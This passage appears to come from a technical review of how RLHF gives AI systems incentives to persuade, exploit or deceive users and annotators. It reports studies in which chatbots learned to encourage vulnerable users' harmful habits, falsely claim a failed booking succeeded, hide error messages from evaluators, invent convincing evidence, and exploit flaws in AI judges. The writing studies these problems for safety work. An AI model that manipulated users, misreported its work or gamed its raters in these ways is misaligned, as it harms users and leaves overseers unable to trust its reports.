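Averaging creates the incentive to persuade her. If the reward model took her group as an input, it would give 10 points each time she was shown content B, for a total of 30, while persuading her could earn at most 20, even if she came to love content A. By contrast, a reward model that could not distinguish Bob's two states sometimes removed the incentive to convert him. The cases also differ in that Bob always stayed to be shown the next item.

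If the group-B user stayed whatever happened, the best policy would be to show her content A three times for 12 points. This would serve her badly, but persuading her would only waste a step. Her opinion affects the best policy because it determines whether there are any later steps to score. It could also matter if, instead of leaving, she complained to a moderator or kept asking for content B until the system had to supply it. In each case her state of mind affects the reward by changing later situations, which a static reward does not prevent. The incentive is also direct, since being able to set her attitude without using a step would raise the total from 8 to 12.

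Training that scores one reply at a time therefore gives no reward for converting her. The best single step is to show content A for 4 points, and her leaving afterwards does not lower that score. Carroll and colleagues observe that ordinary RLHF for chatbots works in roughly this way, optimising the next reply rather than the whole conversation. Under such training, a minority may get answers meant for someone else, but the policy earns no reward for changing what they want.

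If conversations are long enough, persuading users can earn more reward even when the policy cannot tell the groups apart. Suppose the policy has to treat everyone alike at the start, and persuasion has no effect on group A. Over three steps, showing content A from the first step earns an average of 8.8 per user, because group A stays, while persuading everyone first earns 8. Over four steps, persuading everyone first earns more, with an average of 12 compared with 11.2.

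The result is more sensitive to the zero point of the scale. Subtracting 5 from every score, including the one for persuasion, doesn't change people's preferences between the options. But the best policy is then to show the group-B user content A at once, so that she leaves and the losses stop at −1, whereas persuading her first would total −7. Comparisons don't determine this constant, which has no effect on the best policy when all conversations have the same length but can change it when users can end them. A developer who relied on comparisons could therefore get a policy that converts the minority or one that drives it away, depending on the constant.

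### When the system can tell users apart

A reward that varied with the user would have protected the group-B user from persuasion, but it can also expose other users to treatment that an averaged reward would have discouraged. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this risk with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Micah Carroll, who led the DR-MDP analysis, is joint first author of that paper, so the experiment is not entirely independent of the theory.

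The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained chatbot from Meta. They optimised it directly for users' approval, without first learning and freezing a reward model. In each round the chatbot talked to thousands of simulated users, and another language model, prompted to take the user's point of view, rated its replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the chatbot on these conversations using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

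The researchers first tested four settings in which every user was exploitable. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even in settings where the chatbot had been almost entirely safe at the start. The chatbot encouraged users who wanted to drink, steal or hit someone. When a booking tool failed, it told users the booking had been made. It left out the drawbacks of risky habits that users were considering, and it agreed with users' political views, however extreme.

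Real users are not all exploitable, so in the therapy setting the researchers made only some of the simulated users exploitable. Background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the simulator had them reward it for encouraging their bad habits. The notes described the other users as independent, and the simulator had them reward sensible advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' bad habits while behaving properly with almost everyone else.

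The word "gullible" might have been an obvious cue, so Williams and colleagues tested versions without it, in a population split evenly between the two kinds of user. In one version, the notes differed only in saying that exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than before, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another version, both kinds of user began with identical text, so the chatbot could tell them apart only through the conversation. Three quarters of conversations with exploitable users then turned harmful, as did a fifth of those with the others. This resembles the policy that showed every user conspiracy theories once to find out who would convert.

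A single averaged reward would have discouraged all of this. Suppose exploitable users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 4, while other users rate encouragement 2 and honest advice 7. If 2 per cent of users are exploitable, a reward model that cannot tell the two groups apart scores encouragement at about 2.1 and honest advice at about 6.9 for everyone. Targeting exploitable users raises the reward only when the score depends on who the user is, either because each user rates her own conversation or because the reward model receives the notes about her as input.

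The experiment is better evidence that chatbots exploit people than that they change them. Each therapy conversation contained a single reply, so nothing the chatbot did to a user's state of mind could affect a later score. The chatbot found users who already rewarded bad advice and gave it to them. The researchers call this "feedback gaming" because they think "tampering" suggests a deeper and more lasting change. Their setting on risky habits comes closer to an influence incentive. A simulated user who took up the habit enjoyed it and rated the next reply more highly, and the chatbot learned to make her more likely to take it up. The researchers concede that this setup is unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm than one or two turns. The experiment did not test long-run conversion of the kind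 in the content example.

The ratings are also simulated rather than given by real people. Williams and colleagues respond that their result needs only a small fraction of users to reward harmful replies, and the thumbs-up ratings that Sharma and colleagues collected from real Claude users make that fairly plausible.

The researchers tried two main remedies. Mixing standard safety examples into the training did little, even at 75 per cent of the data. Using a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training worked better, though none of the four variants was best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of wanting the booking. The filter struggled to catch this, even though the researchers had noted in its instructions that users could not see the error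 and had listed hiding it as an example of deception.

Ordinary evaluations also did not reveal the problem. On two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, the chatbot trained on a user population in which 2 per cent were exploitable scored the same as before training. Adding safety examples improved such scores but left most of the harmful behaviour in place, so the better scores could falsely reassure a developer.

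### Rewards that keep the disagreement

An average score doesn't show whether everybody mildly likes a reply or half of people love it and half hate it. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model produces a distribution of scores for each reply. One version of the model outputs a mean and a spread, and another outputs probabilities for ten possible scores. When people have chosen between two replies, training adjusts the distributions so that comparing a random draw from each predicts the choice. A developer can then find the replies that divide people, or optimise a low percentile of the distribution instead of its mean.

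They tested the idea on comparisons in which some labels recorded which reply was more helpful and others recorded which was less harmful. The reward model had no information about which question a label answered. They then used 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a chatbot produce what it should refuse. The jailbreak rate below is how often a reward model preferred the unsafe reply, and accuracy is how often it agreed with people about helpfulness on harmless prompts.

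| Reward model | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, using the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, using the 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, using the 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Roughly halving the jailbreak rate is worth losing two points of accuracy, but the disagreement was partly artificial. The researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the other standard, because otherwise a reward model could have predicted from the prompt which standard applied. They also tested a conflict between two instructions, not between two groups of users, and did not train a chatbot on the result.

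In the content example, a low percentile gives both A and B a score of −5, since a large group dislikes each. The policy then gains nothing by converting anyone to A. It does best with material that everyone scores at 0. The drawback is that any sizeable group can veto what another group loves. Persuasion also scores 0, so the method does not discourage it either.

The method relies on its assumptions to supply any information missing from the comparisons. It draws the two scores independently, even though one person judges both replies, and in the content example anyone who likes A dislikes B. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open the question of when the learned distributions are accurate.

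A personalised reward model takes the user's identity or history as an input, so it can also learn who holds which view. It would recognise the group-B user and show her content B three times. But it also supplies the user-specific scores that the therapy chatbot exploited. Williams and colleagues expect the effects they found to get worse if developers train a separate component for each user. They compare the outcome to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular cue triggers, because harm confined to one profile will rarely appear in a general test.

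Personalisation also brings back the problems of learning from a single person who can change. Her reward is locked in if the developer freezes it at the start, and the incentives of the real-time objective return if it tracks her present state.

### Choosing the voting rule

A developer who dislikes the Borda count could pick another rule on purpose. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that several other rules need only the share of people who prefer each option in each pair, which a model can learn from ordinary comparisons. Copeland's rule, for example, ranks each option by its head-to-head wins minus its losses. It would put $a$ first in the three-way example because $a$ beats both other options.

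Many other rules cannot be computed from these comparisons. Suppose one person ranks three options $b, a, c$ and another ranks them $c, a, b$. Every pair is then tied, and the same is true if the rankings are $a, b, c$ and $c, b, a$. A rule that gave extra credit for first places would favour $b$ over $a$ in the first case and $a$ over $b$ in the second, but the comparisons are the same in both. Among rules that award points by rank, only the Borda count and its rescalings can be computed from such data.

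People can also try to change the result by misreporting their preferences. In the three-way example, the 60 per cent who love $a$ could pretend to prefer $c$ to $b$. The Borda counts would then be 0.57 for $a$, 0.53 for $c$ and 0.40 for $b$, so $a$ would win. This requires coordination and some knowledge of what others will say, so the risk is greater when an organised group supplies much of the feedback than when the feedback comes from scattered users.

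A fairer voting rule would do little to help the group-B user, because with only two kinds of content, the Borda count, Copeland's rule and simple majority all put A first. A ranking also doesn't determine whether persuasion yields the most reward, because that depends on the gaps between scores. If content B had scored 3.5 instead of 1, the ranking would be the same, but the sequence B, B, A would total 11, more than the 8 from persuasion. Reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, so a developer who starts from votes still has to turn the ranking into numbers, and those numbers determine which kinds of influence increase the total reward.

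### Leaving no one's judgement worse off

Carroll and colleagues propose an objective that avoids adding different people's or different selves' scores. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if every reward function in $\Theta$ scores it at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

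The ParetoUD objective accepts any passing policy that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better by one reward function and at least as good by the rest. Scores from different reward functions are never compared with each other, so it doesn't matter if one self uses a more generous scale than another.

ParetoUD can permit influence. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they took up, but all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying undecided is worst. ParetoUD therefore allows an assistant to encourage either career.

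The rule can be applied to the group-B user alone if persuasion would give her group A's tastes. Group B's scores are then those of her original self, and group A's are those of her persuaded self. Let doing nothing be worth 0 to both. Persuading her and showing content A twice fails, because her original self scores it at −10. Showing B, B, A passes, with 15 from her original self and 0 from her persuaded self. Showing content B throughout is exactly what she wants, but it fails because her persuaded self would score it at −15. She therefore loses half of the 30 points she could have had, because the rule protects tastes she may never have.

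The protection is also weaker if the policy can act at random. The rule constrains expected totals, so it permits a policy that persuades her with probability 0.6 and otherwise shows B, B, A. Her original self scores this policy at $0.6 \times (-10) + 0.4 \times 15 = 0$, no worse than inaction, and her converted self scores it at 12. No other policy that passes the rule is better for one self without being worse for the other, so ParetoUD accepts this one even though it will probably convert her.

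For Bob, Derek and Diana, however, inaction is the only policy that satisfies ParetoUD. Carroll and colleagues define ParetoUD over the reward functions that one person could come to have, and only suggest that their framework might extend to the changing preferences of a group. If every user had to approve of every conversation, a chatbot with millions of users would rarely find anything useful to do. If each conversation were judged only by the reward functions its own user could come to have, the developer would need to know those functions for each user, which requires more personal information than a personalised reward does. Carroll and colleagues also expect ParetoUD to be among the hardest of their objectives to optimise, and doubt that developers would want to use anything so conservative.

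## Annotators who are not the users

People who press thumbs-up on a chatbot are rating their own conversations, which Carroll and colleagues call first-person feedback. Developers also collect what the paper calls third-person feedback, from people who only read transcripts, like the contractors who judged replies for the clinic's therapy chatbot. With third-person feedback, a patient's change of mind raises the score only if it leads to something the contractors reward. Carroll and colleagues conclude in a footnote that the system then has a direct incentive to influence the annotator, but not the people in the transcripts.

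### A target who has gone home

This conclusion looks odd if the developer freezes the reward model, because the contractors then finish their work before policy training starts and nothing the policy writes can reach them. Even if the system could set a contractor's beliefs during policy training, doing so would not change any score. By the causal definition, the system therefore has no direct incentive to influence the contractors, and the footnote is wrong if it refers to the actual people who gave the feedback.

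It makes more sense as a claim about the kind of reader they were. Let $\theta_0$ be an annotator's cognitive state before she reads a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, and let $h(\theta_0, y)$ be her state afterwards. If she gives a numerical score once she has finished reading, the reward model learns

$$\hat R(x,y) \approx R_{h(\theta_0,\,y)}(x,y)$$

The reply appears twice on the right-hand side because the annotator judges it and because reading it affects her state of mind when she judges. Freezing the reward model holds the whole expression fixed, including that effect.

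Suppose a patient asks whether she can stop taking her medication. A careful reply tells her to ask her doctor first. A confident reply says that stopping is safe and cites a study that does not exist. Annotators who recognise that the citation is fake give the careful reply 6 and the confident one 3. But the citation convinces 70 per cent of annotators, who give the confident reply 9, so its average is $0.7 \times 9 + 0.3 \times 3 = 7.2$. The policy can now gain 1.2 points whenever it invents such a citation, even with no annotator present. It has an incentive to write what *would* persuade a typical annotator, and whether a text would do so depends only on the text and on what annotators were like when they gave the feedback.

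### Standard RLHF as a final-reward objective

Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to the final-reward objective, which scores every step by the person's judgement at the end, because annotators judge a reply after reading it. Each step is a token, the word or fragment of a word that a chatbot produces at a time. The annotator's opinion develops as she reads, and her opinion at the last token determines the score for the whole reply. Carroll and colleagues admit that treating every token as a chance to influence her stretches the idea of preference change. But the comparison offers an explanation of why chatbots flatter and deceive, because RLHF may train them to persuade annotators with flattery, an air of authority or hidden information.

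The comparison needs an extra assumption because a transcript normally contains nothing about the annotator, so the state-expressivity assumption fails. Carroll and colleagues suggest assuming instead that every annotator begins each item in the same state $\theta_0$, perhaps because they have all read the same guidelines. If annotators also react to a text in the same way, the text alone determines their final state, and the reward model needs no information about who they are. If their reactions differ, as they did to the invented citation, the policy can still learn whatever scores best on average.

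When annotators compare two replies, the first one they read probably affects how they judge the second. For example, one reply might cite an impressive study while a more careful one advises asking a doctor. An annotator who reads about the study first may find the careful reply uninformed because it doesn't mention the study. If she reads the careful reply first, its advice may make her warier of the study. Showing the replies in random order prevents either from always benefiting from its position, but it doesn't remove the first reply's influence on each comparison.

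The starting state can also vary with working conditions. If annotators are tired or impatient at different times, much of the effect averages out over many labels. But *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that annotators who share working conditions may share a bias that agreement checks will not remove. For example, if pay rewards speed, annotators might all skim and agree on which reply looks better at a glance.

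Carroll and colleagues offer another reading, in which each step is a whole reply and standard RLHF, which optimises only the next reply, resembles a myopic objective. They leave open whether the score comes from the annotator's state before or after the reply. The state afterwards seems the better description, because she can't judge a reply that she hasn't read. If so, the myopic objective is a final-reward objective with a horizon of one step, which was already long enough to make converting Bob worthwhile.

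### When the user is influenced too

The invented study would probably convince the patient as well as the annotator, since neither can easily check it. She might then stop taking her medication. If the policy optimises one reply at a time, her change of mind doesn't affect its reward and is a by-product of writing for annotators. The change still counts as influence by Carroll and colleagues' definition, and it could harm her more than it harms the annotator, who isn't taking the medication.

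Some replies would persuade only the annotator. If the chatbot misreports test results that the contractor cannot see, the contractor may think the reply is thorough, but a patient who has the results will notice the error. Other replies influence only the patient. A contractor who already thought chatbots should be sympathetic may give a high score to a reply that sympathetically confirms a patient's fear of her neighbours. That reply may deepen the patient's fear without changing the contractor's mind.

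A policy can also influence the patient as a way to persuade the annotator. The therapy chatbot had a direct incentive to make patients dependent because the reward model wrongly counted their thanks as satisfaction. If contractors who read whole conversations make the same mistake, a policy trained on whole conversations has a direct incentive to influence the user, even though the user gives no feedback. In the same footnote, Carroll and colleagues note that an incentive to influence the annotator may correspond to an incentive to influence the person in the transcript, but they leave the details to future work.

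Third-person feedback can protect users too. Suppose annotators share natural Bob's opinion of conspiracy theories and score every exposure at −100, however much the converted Bob enjoys it. Their scores amount to a privileged reward under which the best policy leaves him alone. This protection lasts as long as his enthusiasm doesn't win them over. Let $q$ be the share of annotators who give +100 to an exposure after reading how delighted the converted Bob is. Over ten steps, with inaction worth zero, constant exposure earns

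$$-100 + 9\,(200q - 100)$$

which is positive only if $q$ is above $5/9$, or about 56 per cent. When Bob gave the feedback himself, his own conversion was enough.

### Annotators who see only part of what happened

A system can also get a better score by controlling what annotators know. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which shares three authors with the DR-MDP paper, analysed annotators who see only part of a system's behaviour. In the paper's model, an annotator's values are fixed and she carries nothing over from one item to the next, so a policy can affect her only through her beliefs about the current item.

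Let $\vec s$ be the full sequence of events, $G(\vec s)$ its true value to the annotator, and $\vec O(\vec s)$ the part she sees. From this she forms a belief $B$ about what happened, and she judges the sequence by its expected value under that belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = \sum_{\vec s\,'} B\big(\vec s\,' \mid \vec O(\vec s)\big)\, G(\vec s\,')$$

If what happened fully determines what the annotator sees, and she supplies unlimited comparisons, ordinary reward learning recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant. The best policy for the learned reward therefore maximises $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, instead of the true average $J(\pi)$.

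The annotator can be mistaken in two directions:

$$E^+(\vec s) = \max\big(0,\ G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) - G(\vec s)\big), \qquad E^-(\vec s) = \max\big(0,\ G(\vec s) - G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)\big)$$

$E^+$ measures how far she overestimates what happened, and $E^-$ how far she underestimates it. Compared with some reference policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average $E^+$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average $E^-$ but also a lower $J$, so that it reduces her underestimation but performs worse overall. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

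They prove that, in this setting, a policy that is optimal for $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not for $J$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a policy that is optimal for $J$ but not for $J_{\text{obs}}$. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything.

In one example from Lang and colleagues, a software agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. Installing the drivers earns 1 point and installing CUDA successfully earns 10. A failed attempt loses 5 points, and hiding the error message loses 1 more. The annotator sees only a log. If only the drivers appear in it, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and suppressed the message. The table gives expected values for two of the cases that Lang and colleagues tested, calculated from their formulas. "Suspicion" is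 the probability that the annotator assigns to a hidden failure when only the drivers appear in the log.

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True value (50% success) | As it looks (50% suspicion) | True value (10% success) | As it looks (90% suspicion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

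When the installation succeeds half the time, the agent should try it and report any error, but hiding errors looks better. This is deceptive inflation. When the installation rarely succeeds, the agent should stop, but a suspicious annotator reads the short log as a sign of concealment. The best-scoring policy then attempts an installation that will probably fail, to avoid that suspicion. This is overjustification, and it lowers true value by 3.5 points.

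Hiding errors stops being worthwhile only when the annotator is very suspicious. She values a failure that she can see at $1 - 5 = -4$. If she assigns probability $p_H$ to a hidden failure, she values a log that does not mention CUDA at $1 - 6p_H$, which is above −4 whenever $p_H$ is below $5/6$. Even an annotator who is 80 per cent sure that the agent is hiding a failure therefore rewards the agent for hiding it, because the alternative explanation, that the agent never tried, is harmless.

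An annotator who knew exactly which policy produced the log, and reasoned perfectly about it, would make no error on average. Freezing the reward model makes this harder to achieve, because its scores continue to reflect the annotator's original level of trust in a silent log. Hidden failures become common after training, and an annotator who discovered this would trust such a log less.

Lang and colleagues gave the reward-learning algorithm a correct model of what annotators see and believe. In four toy cases where ordinary RLHF failed, this led to the best policy in three. The exception was the case where the installation succeeds half the time. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the algorithm cannot learn from any number of comparisons how much the annotator dislikes suppression in successful runs. The comparisons leave some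 ambiguity in the 10 per cent case as well, and the researchers attribute the success there to luck. A developer would also need to know what real annotators believe, which is much harder than knowing what simulated ones believe.

### Misleading real evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training makes people worse at judging a model's answers. They trained a small model, Llama-2-7B, to pick between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. They trained one version with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of such arguments, and another with a general reward model fitted to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. They also trained a small model to write programs. They had too little human feedback on programs to fit a reward model,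 so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in a benchmark, to imitate how people in a pilot study had checked programs.

Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer about the passage was right. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct, measured on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

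| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models were right barely more often after RLHF than before. An error rate of 58.5 per cent is worse than guessing between two answers. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the passages and spent slightly longer on programs after RLHF than before it, so they weren't being lazy.

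Wen and colleagues recruited these evaluators separately from the people whose judgements were used to train the reward models. The policies had therefore learned to persuade a certain kind of reader, so an incentive to influence annotators can still affect what a policy writes after those annotators have left. After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when defending a wrong answer. Incorrect programs became harder to read, and some passed every test that an evaluator wrote.

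Training the models on correctness made them more accurate and far less misleading when they were wrong. This suggests that the problem came from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning. The size of the effect is harder to generalise, because the experiment used two tasks, small models and strict time limits. The task-specific reward model had learned from evaluators who had no time limit, so part of the effect may come from testing its policy on people who had less time. Many users are in even more of a hurry than those people, and someone who asks a chatbot about a document to avoid reading it is less likely to catch the error in the same polished argument.

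### How optimisation amplifies agreement

More recent work explains when training on a fixed reward makes this kind of behaviour more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief. Before RLHF, the model agrees with the belief in a share $p$ of its replies. Training reweights replies by their reward $r$ as in the earlier example of over-optimisation, here with a factor of $e^{\beta r}$, so a larger $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among replies that agree, and $m_0$ its average among those that don't. The share of replies that agree changes by

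$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Suppose the model agrees 30 per cent of the time and every agreeing reply scores one point higher than every correction. Agreement rises to about 54 per cent with $\beta = 1$ and to 76 per cent with $\beta = 2$. If the model had initially agreed only 1 per cent of the time, agreement would rise to 2.7 per cent at $\beta = 1$, because there would be few agreeing replies to amplify.

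Whether weak optimisation increases or decreases sycophancy depends on whether agreeable replies or corrections have the higher average reward. Under strong optimisation, the highest-scoring replies matter most, so sycophancy can increase even when corrections score higher on average, if a few agreeable replies get extremely high scores. A developer who compares only averages could miss this problem.

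Optimisation only amplifies a preference for agreement that is already in the reward. Shapira and colleagues trace that preference, in their theory, to bias in the annotators' comparisons. In their computational experiments, reward gaps were common and led to behavioural drift in every configuration they tried. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed human preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views.

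Annotators who are not the users have less obvious reasons to favour a chatbot that agrees with the user. Some may share the user's false belief, some may think agreement is polite, and some may be persuaded by the chatbot's argument. The reward model learns to favour agreement in all three cases, but the reply has influenced only the annotators it persuaded. Sycophancy learned from annotators therefore does not always show that the chatbot has learned to persuade them, even when it goes on to entrench users' beliefs.

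Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement that is just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its level before training. The resulting policy is otherwise as close as possible to the one RLHF would have produced. Their measure of sycophancy counts only agreement with false beliefs, so developers using it have to know which of the users' beliefs are false.

### Rating after the consequences are known

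A developer could instead wait to collect ratings until annotators know how the advice turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that people who rate advice straight away are rating their own forecast of its results, and the advice itself can make that forecast too optimistic. If they see the results first, the system gains less by raising their hopes. Collecting such feedback from real life would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so the researchers simulate the outcomes. The simulation can use the AI system's own predictions, even inaccurate ones, provided they don't depend on what the system told the user.

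They trained shopping chatbots in this way and compared them with chatbots trained on immediate ratings. In a study, 200 participants had to find a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. A chatbot told them about features they couldn't see. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return their purchase.

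| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

True utility is −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable purchase, it is the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid. Customers of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings would have been better off, on average, buying nothing, yet their immediate ratings were about as high as those from the other chatbot's customers.

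The human participants only tested the finished chatbots. During training, Llama-3.1-70B, a larger language model, had played the customers, simulated the outcomes and supplied the ratings. The tasks also suited hindsight, because each had a clear requirement and the outcome showed whether the product met it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect. It would be hard, for example, to simulate convincingly whether a patient will still depend on her therapy chatbot in a year.

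Even perfect hindsight would correct only some kinds of influence. In DR-MDP terms, hindsight moves the final judgement to a later date, which works for televisions because by then the outcome has corrected the buyer's false belief. But if Bob rated his conversations a month later and was still a conspiracy theorist, he would score every exposure at +100. Hindsight also helps only if the outcome reveals what the annotator could not see. In the software example, the annotator might learn the next day that CUDA is missing, but it would be missing whether the agent had stopped early or hidden a failure. To tell these cases apart, she would have to see whatever damage the failed attempt had done.

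### When the annotator is an AI model

Liang and colleagues describe language models as a standard way to evaluate other models' outputs and choose training data for reward models. Replacing human annotators with AI judges changes several parts of the argument.

The assumption that annotators begin each item in the same state becomes realistic when the annotator is a judge model with fixed parameters and instructions, because it doesn't get tired or remember the last transcript. But the reply it reads still affects its internal processing and so its score, just as reading affected $\theta$ in the human case. A single judge can also make the same error in every label. Adding more labels from that judge won't average the error out, which makes this an extreme case of annotators who share a bias.

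An AI judge may also score the policy's outputs throughout training, so it remains available to be influenced. The policy's output affects the judge's internal state, and setting that state would change the reward, so the incentive to influence the judge is direct in the causal sense. The same is true of an ordinary reward model, which is usually a language model with a numerical output. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the term "LLM-judge" for both. Freezing a reward model fixes how it responds to a given text, but the policy can still search for texts that it scores highly.

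That study examined training on tasks where answer quality can't be checked automatically. Policies trained with ordinary judges, which give a verdict without reasoning through it first, received rising scores from the judge used in training. But as training went on, their scores from a separate judge, used as the gold standard, began to fall. The same over-optimisation occurs with reward models learned from people. Because the gold-standard judge is also a model, the result shows that the policies learned to score well with a particular judge, but it doesn't establish what human readers would have thought.

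Whether this affects users depends on which flaw in the judge the policy has found. A meaningless phrase that raises the judge's score may only puzzle users, but an invented study can mislead both a judge and a patient, especially if the judge was trained on human preferences. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which of a judge's known flaws a policy learns to exploit, so that developers can screen judges before training. To protect users, that screening would have to give particular weight to flaws that people share with the judge.

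AI judges could help with limited attention, since they can read a log of thousands of lines, but they can't see an error message that the agent kept out of the log. Even a judge that notices every false statement may approve an accurate, sympathetic reply that is likely to make a lonely patient more dependent, if the judge's instructions mention only accuracy and sympathy.

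## Reward models retrained on new feedback

A policy can influence an AI judge throughout training if the judge scores every output. It can again influence human annotators and users whenever the developer asks them for new feedback and retrains the reward model on it. The policy's behaviour can then affect how the next reward model scores it, which was not possible while the reward model was frozen.

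### From behaviour to the next reward model

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, drew a diagram of reward modelling in which the reward model keeps learning while the agent acts. Two equations describe it:

$$D_i = G(S_1, A_1, \dots, S_i, A_i;\ \Theta^H), \qquad R_i = M(S_i \mid D_1, \dots, D_{i-1})$$

Here $S_i$ and $A_i$ are the state and action at step $i$. $D_i$ is the feedback people give. It depends, through a process $G$, on their preferences $\Theta^H$ and on everything the agent has done so far. The reward model $M$ learns from all earlier feedback and scores the current state. An action at step 1 can therefore change the reward at step 2 by changing the feedback ($A_1 \to D_1 \to R_2$).

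Nobody's mind changes along this path, because $\Theta^H$ has no time index. The system can still gain by controlling what people get to judge. For example, a therapy chatbot that gives poor advice on medication might change the subject whenever a patient brings it up. Annotators would then never see the advice, and the next reward model would not learn to penalise it. To represent influence on people, we have to let their preferences vary over time and add an arrow from the agent's actions, which gives a longer path:

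$$A_1 \to \Theta^H_2 \to D_2 \to R_3$$

Suppose a developer fits a reward model to natural Bob and uses it for ten steps, then asks Bob for his current judgement and uses a retrained model for ten more. Suppose also that inaction is worth zero to either Bob. The best plan over the 20 steps leaves him alone for nine steps and exposes him to conspiracy theories on the tenth, just before the developer returns. That exposure scores −100, but the retrained model scores each of the next ten exposures at +100, so the plan totals 900. With the first reward model frozen, no plan could total more than zero. If the developer retrained after every step, the objective would be the real-time one, and 20 exposures would total 1,800.

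A policy will learn this plan only if it is trained on the sum of rewards from before and after the update. If the developer optimises each policy against one reward model at a time, the first policy leaves Bob alone on the tenth step too, because an exposure there would only reduce its reward.

Selection can produce the same behaviour without planning. Suppose the developer tries several versions of the policy and keeps whichever scores highest after retraining. If one version happens to expose Bob on the tenth step and scores highest as a result, the developer will keep it, even though nothing in its training rewarded looking ahead.

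Retraining can also amplify accidental influence. If one policy converts some users as a side effect, their judgements enter the next round of feedback. In the earlier calculation, the reward model could not tell the two Bobs apart. Inaction was worth 10 to natural Bob and −100 to influenced Bob, and exposure became the better action once influenced Bob supplied more than about 35 per cent of the feedback. If converted users pass that share, the next reward model will score exposure higher for everyone, and the next policy would then convert the remaining users. Retraining also may not release a person from lock-in, because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, someone whom the system has kept in one state may ask to stay there.

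The policy keeps these habits even if its own training ends before release. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues note that a deployed policy with fixed parameters receives no reward but still acts as if it were optimising its training reward.

### Learning processes that an agent can rig

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that limit an agent's ability to influence what it learns. The paper describes a learning process $\rho$ by the probability $P(R \mid h, \rho)$ that the process assigns to each reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$ of the agent's actions and observations.

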